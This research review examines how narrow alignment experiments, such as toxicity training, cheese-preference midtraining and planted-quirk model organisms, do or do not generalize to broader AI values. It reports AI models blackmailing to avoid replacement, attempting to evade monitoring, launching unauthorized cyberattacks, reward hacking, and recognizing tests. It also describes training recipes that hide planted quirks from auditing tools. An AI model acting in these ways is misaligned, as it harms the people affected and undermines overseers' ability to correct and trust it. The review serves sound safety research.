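The training improved results in all four settings, though sometimes only mildly. This extends Kutasov and colleagues' finding to another company's model.

Some early versions of the data had side effects that none of these tests would measure. The Google DeepMind researchers wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and each training example looked sensible on its own. But together the examples taught the model to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

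DPO was also a problem because it mostly made the rejected responses extremely improbable instead of making the preferred ones more likely. That might be enough for toxicity, where the whole aim is to avoid the toxic continuation, but a model that avoids one particular piece of bad advice may still give another.

### Good behavior in chat and bad behavior with tools

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the blackmail came from a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which was mostly ordinary chat and included no agentic tool use. That was enough while people mainly used the models for chat. When it was used as an agent, the model seems to have fallen back on what it learned from its pretraining data, where many of the AIs are science fiction characters.

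Several results fit this explanation. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude, which suggests its safety training was partly tied to the name. In another experiment, training a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The researchers also added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to chat exercises that train models to handle harmful requests, without changing the users' messages. Honeypot scores improved somewhat faster with these exercises in the training mix, even though the tools were of no use for the requests, so the earlier training had been narrow partly because of its format.

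Chat tests can miss severe misbehavior by agents. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 programming and other environments where they knew it could cheat. In simulations, it then carried out unauthorized cyberattacks and tried to evade monitoring. But it looked no different from an ordinary model in chat tests, as Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Toxicity prompts are very simple chat tests, so we should expect them to miss such behavior too.

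### From cheese to blackmail

Some researchers develop a method on a trivial behavior and then test it on one that matters. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) started with preferences about cheese. A model trained on examples of preferring cream cheese to Brie may learn to value affordable things, to value American things, or only to like cream cheese, because the examples are consistent with all three.

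The researchers wrote two versions of a model spec, a document in which a developer describes how a model should behave. One explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by attachment to America. For each spec, they generated a large set of documents discussing it and trained a copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on them. This stage, called midtraining, comes after pretraining and before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

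The first copy came to prefer affordable options in art, transportation and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies given the documents but not trained on the cheese conversations generalized less well, so both the documents and the conversations contributed.

A preference about cheese is as convenient to study as toxicity, but it has the same weakness. Choosing cream cheese does not conflict with any other aim the model has, so the experiment cannot show whether a value learned this way would survive such a conflict.

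Li, Wichers and colleagues then wrote a spec about self-preservation, which explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They used it to midtrain two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, fine-tuned them on simple conversations, and tested them as email agents that discover they may be replaced. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Fine-tuning without midtraining left the rates at 48% and 14%, even when the examples included written-out reasoning.

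The two steps test whether one finding transfers: that documents explaining the reasons for a behavior affect what a model learns from examples of it. Nobody expected the preference for cream cheese itself to prevent blackmail. The second step tested the finding under two conditions that were absent from the cheese step: the model had to identify the opportunity for harm by itself, and behaving well meant accepting its own replacement.

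The second step also changed the model family, the size and the starting point. In an online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers explained that only the agent experiments started with models that were already assistants, because the team wanted to know whether the method would help models like those in real use. The method worked despite these changes, which suggests that it is fairly robust. If it had failed, the researchers could not have told which change caused the failure.

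After the result for agents, the researchers no longer needed the cheese experiment as evidence that midtraining reduces blackmail, but it still helps show why the method works. Both copies of the Llama model were trained on the same cheese conversations, so the difference in their values must come from the documents.

The benefit of midtraining may shrink as developers use more fine-tuning data. With up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, fine-tuning alone also brought one of the Qwen models almost to zero. When both methods score near zero, the test cannot distinguish them, and only a harder test could show whether midtraining still helps.

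### Learning the preference without the safety

Later experiments give reasons not to rely on the cheese result alone. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) put the same cheeses into a constitution with five rules. The other four were to be honest, avoid harm, never game an evaluation and favor America. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on three versions of this constitution, using documents, examples and reinforcement learning. The trained models almost always chose the listed cheeses, which the original model rarely did. But on the agent scenarios, two of the three took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, and the third did so about as often.

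Khursheed and colleagues included the cheeses because gpt-oss-20b did not already prefer them, which made it easy to see whether the training had worked. The cheeses were a good test of the training, but they did not show how the models would behave as agents. None of the five rules was specifically about self-preservation, which may be why these models improved less than those of Li, Wichers and colleagues.

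Baines and colleagues tested how easily later training can undo a value. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter of rules or by choosing the cheapest crews. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both policies lead to the same choice. In test cases where the two policies lead to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

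The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning after replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favored the cheapest crew over the charter. The new model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It was also more sensitive to price, abandoning the charter more often as following it became more expensive. Yet in conversation, the two models knew the charter about equally well and were about equally likely to say they preferred following rules to making a profit.

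In another experiment, Baines and colleagues gave examples of only five of the charter's seven clauses. Midtraining on documents about the whole charter raised the model's adherence to the other two from 19% to 53%. A smaller model improved only from 26% to 37%. The documents therefore helped with rules that the examples did not cover, but not enough for a developer to depend on this method.

These results come mostly from one artificial task, and the researchers usually trained only one model for each condition. The conflicting examples also all favored profit, so they were not random errors. But real training data may well contain consistent errors like these, for example when a reward favors answers that please users over true ones.

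The gap between what a model says and what it does also appeared in more realistic experiments. Google DeepMind's first midtrained models could name more of the intended traits when asked about important values, but did not reliably show those traits in conversation. A questionnaire about values is almost as easy to score as toxicity, and it would have made the training look successful already.

### Whether the model recognizes the test

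A model may score well on a honeypot because it recognized that it was being tested. This recognition is called test awareness or evaluation awareness. Such a model could pass every test and still misbehave when it believes its actions are real.

This possibility is a particular concern for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on research strategy, singles out Anthropic's work on this model's awareness of evaluations as influential. Sonnet 4.5 was also trained on the artificial honeypots, so its low blackmail rate has at least three possible causes. The model may have become less willing to do harm, learned what to do in one kind of scenario, or learned to spot honeypots. It behaves worse in situations far from its training, which is evidence against the first explanation but fits either of the others.

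Researchers can separate these explanations by intervening on the model's activations. If they find a direction that represents being tested, they can suppress it and run the honeypots again. If the model then behaves worse, that would suggest its good score depended partly on recognizing the test. They would also have to suppress random directions for comparison, as Nadaf did in the experiments on recklessness, because any disturbance of the activations might make a model behave worse.

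Another approach is to make the tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations by the UK AI Security Institute in which a model works as a research assistant at an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. The models tested, including Sonnet 4.5, could not reliably tell these simulations from real use. Good behavior in them is therefore harder to dismiss as a response to being tested, but it is evidence only about this kind of work.

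Checking a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested is easier but becoming less reliable. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Such a model could recognize a test without mentioning it.

Later models may also learn about published tests from their training data. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. Newer Claude models may have been trained on text about it, which makes their perfect scores harder to interpret. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) tested models from six developers in new agent simulations, looking for four kinds of failure.

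Believing that it is in a test can also make a model behave worse. In several cybersecurity exercises in 2026, Claude models were told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. They discounted evidence that their targets were real and broke into outside companies' systems. Anthropic wrote in its September assessment of the incidents that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behavior, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that the model cannot solve within the rules. These tests will stay informative only if Anthropic doesn't train its models on close copies of them.

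### Conflicting evidence on how well alignment training generalizes

In his December 2026 statement, Lindsey wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Seven months earlier, Kutasov and colleagues reported that advice, stories and documents about the constitution improved the behavior of Anthropic's models in very different situations.

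The two claims are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training generalizes well, while Lindsey was describing what often happens. The advice data was the best of many attempts, and most developers will also make attempts that work less well. Kutasov and colleagues' first attempt, which used thousands of examples of the right behavior, is one of the clearest cases of poor generalization.

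Training directly against tests sometimes produces improvements that extend beyond those tests. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on several public tests at once. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Using several tests may have helped, since a trick that exploits the format of one test is less likely to work on all of them. But the agents dealt with one failure at a time, so their results are not evidence that training against sycophancy would also reduce deception.

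The results also differ on whether improvements last through later training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on constitutional documents persisted through reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues cite an OpenAI study by Korbak and colleagues in which the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when the models later learned to reason.

One likely reason is that the later training had different aims. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiment, the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, which the documents also encouraged. In the shipping experiment, a few examples trained the model against the value, and it mostly disappeared. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewarded cheating. A developer who finds an improvement partway through training therefore has to check for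 it again at the end, using cases that resemble neither training stage.

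## How the building of a model organism affects the result

Researchers testing whether a training method prevents blackmail can start with a model that already commits it. But to test a tool for discovering hidden aims, they usually have to plant a quirk in a model, such as a secret loyalty, and check whether the tool reveals it.

Two model organisms can have the same quirk but differ in other ways because they acquired it differently, and a tool may respond to those differences instead of the quirk.

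### What different kinds of organism can show

Ward (2026), in *Three types of model organism*, classifies organisms by their purpose.

| Type | Example | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case: makes a problem as hard as possible | A model that hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password | Whether a safety method works in a very hard case |
| Natural: comes from a change to a realistic training process | A model that becomes broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code | That training of this kind can cause the failure |
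| Constructed: has a property because researchers trained directly for it | A model trained to scheme or to believe false facts | How a model with the property behaves |

Success on a worst-case organism is reassuring only if the organism is harder than the cases that matter. A natural organism shows that a failure can happen, but not how often it will, and a failure absent from one organism may still appear elsewhere. A constructed organism can't show how likely a property is to arise on its own. Ward, like Hubinger and colleagues, recommends comparing several organisms built in independent ways.

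Some readers objected that worst-case and constructed organisms are the same, since researchers train both directly for the property they want. One reply was that a worst-case organism only has to be difficult, while a constructed organism only has to be realistic. For example, a model trained to deny its quirk under questioning could be a good test of an interviewing method, but it would not be evidence that models with bad aims tend to deny them.

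As in biology, models can also be classified by where the researcher starts. Some were trained by a developer in the ordinary way, such as Google's Gemma models, and researchers study them to learn about other ordinary models. Others resemble knockout mice, in which biologists disable a gene to find out what it does. One example is a model given all of its assistant training except the part that teaches refusal. Trait models are more like mouse strains that develop a particular disease. Researchers choose the trait first and then look for training that produces it.

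Ward's worst-case and constructed organisms are both trait models. Knockouts are closer to natural organisms, because researchers study both by changing the training and seeing what happens. The main addition to Ward's categories is the ordinary model, which matters for research on toxicity. GPT-2 learned toxic language from its pretraining data without anyone deliberately training it to, so a study of how GPT-2 produces insults is a study of an ordinary model. But if researchers fine-tune GPT-2 only on pairs of toxic and civil text, they have made a trait model whose trait is civility.

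A model's type can also change with its use. GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code is a natural organism for studying the effects of that training. If another researcher uses it to test a misalignment detector, it serves as a trait model, and the test is useful only if models misaligned for other reasons resemble it.

### Traces of narrow training

Researchers testing a method on a model organism may also detect traces of the finetuning that created it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found such traces in 33 organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some of the organisms had learned false facts about subjects such as baking, others gave bad advice, and one had been trained to prefer cats.

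The researchers ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 pieces of text unrelated to the quirk. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated

δ = average of (*h*_organism − *h*_original),

where *h* is the list of activations in the model's middle layer. If training had affected an organism only when its subject came up, δ would contain little information about that subject. But when the researchers translated δ into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 were relevant to the training data at the most informative position. They also added a multiple of δ to the activations while an organism was writing. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model trained on risky financial advice promoted high-growth stocks.

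Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out the purpose of each organism's training. The agent could ask the models up to five questions, and it identified at least the broad purpose for 91% of the organisms. An agent without the results identified it for only 39%, even though it could ask 50 questions.

The likely explanation is overfitting. All the examples in a narrow dataset concern the same subject, so a model can reduce its errors by always favoring that subject. When the researchers reversed the shift along δ in three models, all three got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

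The broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace of this kind. A model that acquired a bad aim from a small part of a large and varied dataset probably wouldn't have such a trace either. A tool that works by detecting the trace could therefore do very well on model organisms but miss the bad aim in a real model.

Some organisms reveal their training data in ordinary output. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) examined models from AuditBench, a collection of organisms with hidden quirks. Several had learned their quirks from invented documents about an AI system called PRISM-4. Of 18,584 outputs from such models, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or the fictional laboratory in the documents. When asked what had inspired an unnamed book's author, a model trained to flatter users credited PRISM-4's way of offering praise. An auditor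 could find this quirk without special tools, but a model that had learned flattery from its users' ratings would not give this clue.

### The same quirk from seven recipes

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the training recipe matters by training the same quirks into models in different ways. They used two base models with about 1 billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, and three harmless quirks. Some models gave false advice about baking cakes, such as setting the oven to 450°F, some favored Italian food, and some brought up submarines whenever the subject was military.

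The most realistic of the seven recipes, which the researchers call integrated training, plants the quirk during the model's original training. Because OLMo 2's preference data are public, the researchers could add or rewrite examples, less than 2.5% of the total, and then repeat the DPO stage. The other six recipes train a finished model further, using DPO, imitation of conversations that show the quirk, or imitation of documents that describe it, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The researchers trained 61 organisms, including some extra versions for checking the results.

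A quirk that appears more often may be easier to find for that reason alone. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the training until organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often, usually within 6 percentage points of the integrated version. They then applied four tools. The logit lens translates activations into the words they make more likely, and the Jacobian lens is a variant that corrects for differences between layers. Activation oracles are language models that describe another model's activations in plain English. The fourth was steering with activation differences, as in Minder and colleagues' experiments.

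Two of the OLMo submarine models show how much the recipe can matter. Each logit-lens score in the table is the total probability of submarine-related words among the top 100 when the lens is applied to the difference between the organism and the original model.

| Recipe | Military prompts where the model mentions submarines | Logit-lens score, last layer | Logit-lens score, one layer earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
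| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.034 | 0.012 |
| Imitation of conversations, without unrelated data | 75.2% | 0.687 | 0.003 |

In the last layer, the second model's score is about 20 times higher than the first's, although it mentions submarines slightly less often. One layer earlier, the first model scores higher. If a researcher had built only one of these models, or looked at only one layer, their conclusion about the logit lens could have depended on which one they chose.

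Integrated training often hid quirks better than the other recipes. Activation oracles and steering had close to their lowest scores on models trained this way, for every quirk and both base models. Distillation, in which a clean model from the other family learns the quirk by imitating an organism's replies, also hid quirks well. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in models distilled from trained organisms, compared with 41.1% in the trained organisms themselves.

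Few other patterns were consistent. A recipe that hid one quirk well might not hide another, and the ranking of recipes sometimes changed with the base model. Generating the training examples differently made the submarine quirk harder to find. Shuffling the data made little difference for the baking quirk, so chance variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the results.

Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated data into the training mostly removed the trace, and they recommended using as much as possible. Szablewski and colleagues' results cast doubt on this remedy. In eight comparisons with the OLMo models, mixing made activation oracles substantially less accurate in two cases and more accurate in two, with little change in the other four. The two studies' results may differ because Szablewski and colleagues kept the quirks equally strong. In some of Minder and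 colleagues' models, mixing also weakened the false beliefs, which could itself have made them harder to detect.

The size of these effects may not carry over from a small model that likes Italian food to a frontier model with a dangerous aim. But anyone who builds a benchmark with larger organisms would need their own evidence that how the organisms are built doesn't affect the results.

### Damage that can hide a quirk

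So far, the problem has mostly been that organisms are too easy to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, studied damage from training, which seems to have the opposite effect on some tools. They propose three criteria for a good organism:

- It has the intended behavior, which appears when the trigger is present and not when it is absent.
- It keeps the original model's general abilities, including its knowledge and the quality of its conversation.
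- Its outputs look natural, meaning that its written reasoning and activations on ordinary prompts resemble those of the original model.

They convert their measures of ability and naturalness into scores from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the organism matches the original. For written reasoning, a judge model sees examples from both models and guesses which one wrote a new piece of reasoning. If the judge is right in a fraction *d* of cases, the score is 2(1 − *d*), capped at 1. The organism therefore scores 1 if the judge is right half the time, as it would be by chance, and 0.5 if the judge is right 75% of the time.

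Wang and colleagues applied these criteria to 80 organisms from Pando, a collection of small Gemma models with hidden rules for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. The organisms had learned their rules by imitating answers. On average, they kept about 86% of the original model's conversation score, and their reasoning scored only 0.47. When Wang and colleagues retrained all 80 on the same rules with DPO, the models regained much of the lost performance.

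The researchers then tried nine interpretability tools on both versions. The logit lens became more useful for recovering the hidden rule mainly in the organisms whose knowledge and conversation had improved most. These and the other health scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how much the logit lens improved. Wang and colleagues also reanalyzed 19 organisms from the Lottery study and found a correlation of 0.76 between general knowledge and how well the logit lens revealed the quirk. This doesn't prove that damage hides quirks, since a recipe could harm a model's knowledge and make its quirk harder to read for separate reasons.

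Damage can also make it unclear what an organism represents. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, wrote 175 questions that a coherent model should answer consistently, and asked each model every question 20 times. A judge model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. If a share *p_k* of the answers takes position *k*, the spread is

*H* = −Σ_k *p_k* ln *p_k*,

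and *e^H* is the effective number of positions. It is 1 if all 20 answers agree and 2 if they split evenly between two positions. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06. In the narrowly trained organisms, *H* was higher by between 0.10 and 0.85, and an increase of 0.85 multiplies the effective number of positions by about 2.3.

When Graham and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code who it was, its answers described five incompatible identities. Another model organism was supposed to have adopted the persona of Adolf Hitler, but it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when it was asked who it was. This suggests it had learned to bring up Hitler in many contexts rather than to have a stable identity as Hitler.

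This is a particular problem for research on values. If 20% of an organism's answers are misaligned, it may have bad values that it sometimes conceals, or its training may have left it with no consistent values. A remedy that makes the second kind of model more consistent might not help with a model that consistently pursues a bad aim. General damage may explain part of the incoherence, since the two least coherent organisms also lost 16 and 20 points on a math test.

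Some changes that look like damage are part of the trait. Arcadia Alignment found that most of the organisms it tested had less consistent preferences than their original models, and many followed instructions less well. In response, one reader pointed out that a model trained to be poetic should be expected to follow precise instructions less well. One of AuditBench's developers explained that they had trained its Qwen models without written reasoning, which probably accounts for the broken reasoning that Arcadia Alignment also reported. Researchers therefore have to decide which changes belong to the trait before they count the others as damage.

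### Why the direction of the error is unknown

A trace of narrow training makes a tool look better than it is, while damage can make it look worse. Suppose that a tool would find a realistic quirk in a share *t* of cases. On an organism, researchers instead measure

*m* = *t* + *a* − *b*,

where *a* is the help the tool gets from the trace and *b* is what it loses because of damage. If the trace were the only problem, researchers would at least know that the tool is no better than it looks. With both problems, *m* can be too high or too low. Take a tool with a *t* of 40%. It scores 60% on an organism with an *a* of 30 points and a *b* of 10, but only 20% on one with an *a* of 5 and a *b* of 25.

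Even the effect of damage is hard to predict. Wang and colleagues trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to have one of three clinical biases: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. They analyzed the 163 copies that had learned their bias well enough. The racial bias was more visible through the Jacobian lens in models with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), while the gender bias was less visible in models that were better at conversation (−0.40). Medical accuracy and conversational ability are different measures of damage, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a reason to doubt that a bias is always easier to detect in a less damaged model.

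A remedy for one artifact can also introduce another. When Wang and colleagues mixed chat data into the training of their clinical models, the written reasoning became less natural in all six comparisons, because the models copied the style of the added data, including its bulleted lists. The activations of these models had shown almost no trace before the mixing, so there was nothing for it to fix. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against mixing unless there is a specific reason for it. But Graham and colleagues found in a few trials that adding harmless data made organisms as coherent as the original model. Mixing may well help with one problem and cause another, so researchers should check which problem an organism has before they choose a remedy.

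Wang and colleagues prefer to average the organism's weights with those of the original model:

*W* = (1 − *q*) *W*_original + *q* *W*_organism.

In one model with the age bias, a *q* of 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before, while the health scores moved closer to the original model's. At 0.6 and below, the bias became too weak. Averaging works only if it reduces the damage faster than it weakens the behavior. Wang and colleagues also warn that their criteria only approximate realism, so optimizing for them could produce an organism that scores well but is unrealistic.

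### What a single recipe can support

If researchers plant a quirk with one recipe and then find it with a tool, they have shown that the tool can find that quirk when it is planted with that recipe. Testing the organism on more prompts makes the result more precise but no more general. Testing more quirks helps, but each one adds less information if they are all planted with the same recipe, just as mice from one litter add less information than mice from different litters.

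Researchers who study how models produce toxic language can avoid much of this problem, because base models learn to produce it in pretraining. But experiments on removing toxicity also depend on how the model is trained. In the DPO experiment on GPT-2 medium, every training pair contrasted toxic with civil text, so this was narrow training too. Narrow training can shift a model's activations even on unrelated text, so some of the shift that seemed to be how DPO made the model civil may come from training on a single subject. Yang and colleagues used the same narrow training on three newer models, so their results can't rule this out.

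Researchers could test this possibility with integrated training. They would train one copy of a model on a full preference dataset with a small share of toxicity pairs added, and another on the toxicity pairs alone, stopping when both copies were equally civil. A third copy, trained on the full dataset without the toxicity pairs, would show which changes come from ordinary preference training. If the toxicity pairs caused the same shift in both settings, the account of DPO would probably apply to the varied training that developers give their assistants. If the shift appeared only after training on toxicity pairs alone, the account would describe a kind of training that few developers use.

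## What makes a narrow result evidence about broader values

A toxicity experiment can be useful even if it does not show that a method would give a model good values. Researchers draw several kinds of conclusion from narrow studies, and some need much less support than others. From least to most demanding, they are:

1. A certain failure is possible.
2. A method fails even on an easy case, so it will fail on harder ones.
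3. A certain mechanism exists.
4. A method works on a deliberately hard case, so it will work on easier ones.
5. A method will work for values in general.

One example is enough to show that a failure is possible. GPT-4o gave malicious answers after training on insecure code, so narrow training can cause broad misalignment, even though the same training had little effect on GPT-4o mini. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists such proof-of-principle demonstrations among the uses of exploratory models, which do not have to represent their targets faithfully. One model's good behavior is much weaker evidence that other models are safe.

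Even showing that something is possible requires a valid measure. Domingues and colleagues warn that when they score a model against known correct answers, an increase in wrong answers may mean that training has damaged the model's knowledge rather than made it more willing to mislead.

Showing that a mechanism exists takes more work because researchers have to intervene inside the model. The DPO experiment on GPT-2 medium showed that training can reduce toxic output without removing the neurons that promote it. Only later tests, which included other models, showed that those neurons account for little of the improvement.

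A conclusion about values in general covers situations nobody has tested, so successful experiments can make it more probable but never prove it.

### Ranking cases by difficulty

Easy-case and worst-case arguments both assume that if a method works on the harder of two cases, it also works on the easier one. In an easy-case argument, toxic language is the easier case and values are the harder one, so if DPO can't stop a model from swearing, it won't give the model good values either. In a worst-case argument, the harder case is a model organism made as difficult as possible, such as a model trained to deny its hidden aim. If an interviewing method uncovers that model's aim, it should also work on a real model that tries less hard to hide its own.

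The premise is plausible for DPO and toxic language, because toxicity seems easier than honesty at most of the stages where the two differ. But difficulty depends on the method. Training a model to reason about ethics might work on a frontier model but do nothing for GPT-2, which is too weak to follow the reasoning. Similarly, riluzole failed in a well-controlled mouse experiment but helps patients.

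A method can even have opposite effects on two behaviors. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) studies methods that train a model to be more consistent, using model organisms with different faults. These methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) but made sycophancy worse. A researcher who had chosen sycophancy as the easy case would have wrongly rejected them for reward hacking.

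Worst-case arguments can also fail. Ward's *Three types of model organism* describes the hope that bad behavior is "strictly harder" to prevent in a worst-case organism than in a real model. When a reader objected that hope is a poor basis for security, Ward replied that researchers need a good reason to believe that prevention is harder in the organism.

Such reasons are difficult to find, because a model organism can be harder to audit in one way and easier in another. Ward counts the AuditBench models as worst-case organisms, but some of them mention the fictional AI system from their training documents in ordinary output. Szablewski and colleagues found that quirks planted during a model's original training were often harder to detect than those planted by the usual methods. A tool could therefore pass a test meant to be very hard and still fail on an ordinary model.

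In *on model organisms 1*, a researcher at Arcadia Impact judges that the AuditBench models are not very representative of models that become deceptive without anyone intending it. This counts against using them as worst cases only if their unusual features make the task easier for the method under test.

### How much a result should change our minds

Since the premise about difficulty is rarely certain, we need a way to say how strong a result is as evidence. One way is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if a conclusion is true divided by its probability if the conclusion is false. Multiplying the odds of the conclusion by this ratio gives the new odds:

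odds after = odds before × *P*(result | the method would align values) / *P*(result | it would not).

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose we initially give a method a 10% chance of being one that would align a model's values. If it would align them, it has a 90% chance of reducing toxicity. If it would not, it still has a 70% chance, because it may teach the model to avoid certain words. Success on toxicity multiplies the initial odds of 1 to 9 by 90/70, giving odds of 1 to 7. The probability that the method would align the model's values therefore rises from 10% to 12.5%.

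| Result | Probability if the method would align values | Probability if it would not | Likelihood ratio | New probability, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on toxicity | 90% | 70% | 1.29 | 12.5% |
| Failure on toxicity | 10% | 30% | 0.33 | 3.6% |
| Success on a dissimilar held-out test | 60% | 10% | 6 | 40% |

Failure on toxicity changes the odds more than success does. It doesn't reduce the probability that the method would align values to zero, because a method that would do so still has a 10% chance of failing on toxicity. This is the chance that the premise about difficulty is false for such a method.

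The dissimilar test is harder, so even a good method fails it 40% of the time. Few bad methods pass it, so success is strong evidence that a method is good. A test that is unlike the training data is useful only if good methods pass it more often than bad ones. An arithmetic test is very unlike toxicity prompts, but good and bad methods would pass it about equally often, so we would learn almost nothing from the result.

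Ten successes on toxicity tests would be much more convincing than one if the tests were independent. A method that doesn't align values would pass all ten 2.8% of the time (0.7^10), while one that does would pass them all 35% of the time (0.9^10). Ten successes would then raise the probability that the method aligns values from 10% to about 58%.

But a method that passes the first test by making certain words less likely will probably pass the other nine the same way. Suppose each success after the first has a probability of 98% if the method would align values and 95% if it would not. Ten successes then raise the probability that the method would align values to only about 16%. One success on the dissimilar test raises it much more.

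In research on emergent misalignment, Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models misaligned by different datasets develop a similar internal direction for misalignment, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Li and colleagues found that this similarity depends on the format of the data. In a Qwen model, training on bad medical advice and training on unpopular aesthetic preferences produced directions with a similarity of 0.80 when both datasets consisted of conversations. The similarity fell to −0.12 when they rewrote the aesthetic preferences as code. Testing more datasets of conversations would probably have kept confirming the shared direction without revealing this limit.

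Researchers can also overcount evidence within a single experiment. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that narrow fine-tuning made a model safer even in categories of harm missing from its training data. But its significance tests treat five answers to the same prompt as five independent trials. Answers to the same prompt tend to be alike, so the tests probably overstate how certain the result is.

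### Conditions for generalizing from a narrow result

A narrow success is strong evidence for a broad conclusion only if the success would be unlikely if the conclusion were false. The following conditions make other explanations of a success less likely, or help researchers judge how likely they are.

Researchers should state which systems and phenomena their conclusion covers, because otherwise nobody can say how probable the result would be if the conclusion were false. *on model organisms 1* asks researchers to decide whether they are studying language models in general, the effects of an intervention, or a particular property. Even "the model is honest" can be ambiguous, because "the model" could mean a language model that answers questions or an agent built on it. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that most current alignment methods focus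 on plain language models and are unlikely to generalize to agents.

Similar behavior can come from different processes, so researchers also have to compare the stages at which the two phenomena could differ. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. The outputs were so similar that a classifier given only the text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, but the activations for the three modes were perfectly separable from the model's 14th layer onward. Some of this separation may come from differences between the situations rather than from the sycophancy itself.

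*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) provides more direct evidence. By adding directions to a model's activations, the researchers could strengthen or weaken one form of sycophancy, such as agreeing with false beliefs, with little effect on others, such as flattery. A finding about agreement may therefore not hold even for flattery, so applying a finding about toxicity to honesty requires a good argument.

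The measure has to capture the behavior. If a method can improve the score without improving the behavior, bad methods will often appear to succeed. Many studies use a language model as the judge. Li and colleagues compared their judge with human ratings of 200 responses and found a rank correlation of 0.60. Random disagreement mostly makes a result less precise, but a consistent error can create a false one. Flaws in the training data can also create false results. In *An Emergent Mirage*, response lengths largely explained why models seemed to have stopped switching back and forth between misalignment and realignment.

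The result should hold across several different behaviors, models and training methods. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, provide evidence about which of these matters most. They trained three models to show more of one trait at a time, from a set of 24, and measured the side effects on the other traits. The side effects of supervised fine-tuning in one model had a correlation of 0.71 with those in the other models, but only 0.42 with the side effects of reinforcement learning in the same model. Trying a second training method may therefore be a harder test than trying a second model. But two of the three models were versions of the same Qwen model, which probably made the correlation between models higher than it would be for unrelated ones.

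Some tests should be far from the training data, because a narrow rule may be enough to pass the nearby ones. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), a model trained to respect limits on what it was permitted to do in one task broke them in none of 48 attempts at that task. In a task it had not trained on, it still committed profitable violations in 27.4% of its runs, compared with 45.2% for a model without the safety training. The training helped, though with 62 runs per model the size of the benefit is uncertain. Testing only on the original task would have suggested that the problem was solved.

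*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) compared two models whose reinforcement learning differed in only 5% of the data. In that 5%, one model received ordinary data and the other received conversations about health that rewarded good behavior, such as truthfulness and caution. The second model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, 14 of them by a statistically significant margin. It did significantly worse on one evaluation. On impossible programming tasks, which a model may try to pass by cheating, it scored 40% for avoiding reward hacking, compared with 13.6% for the other model.

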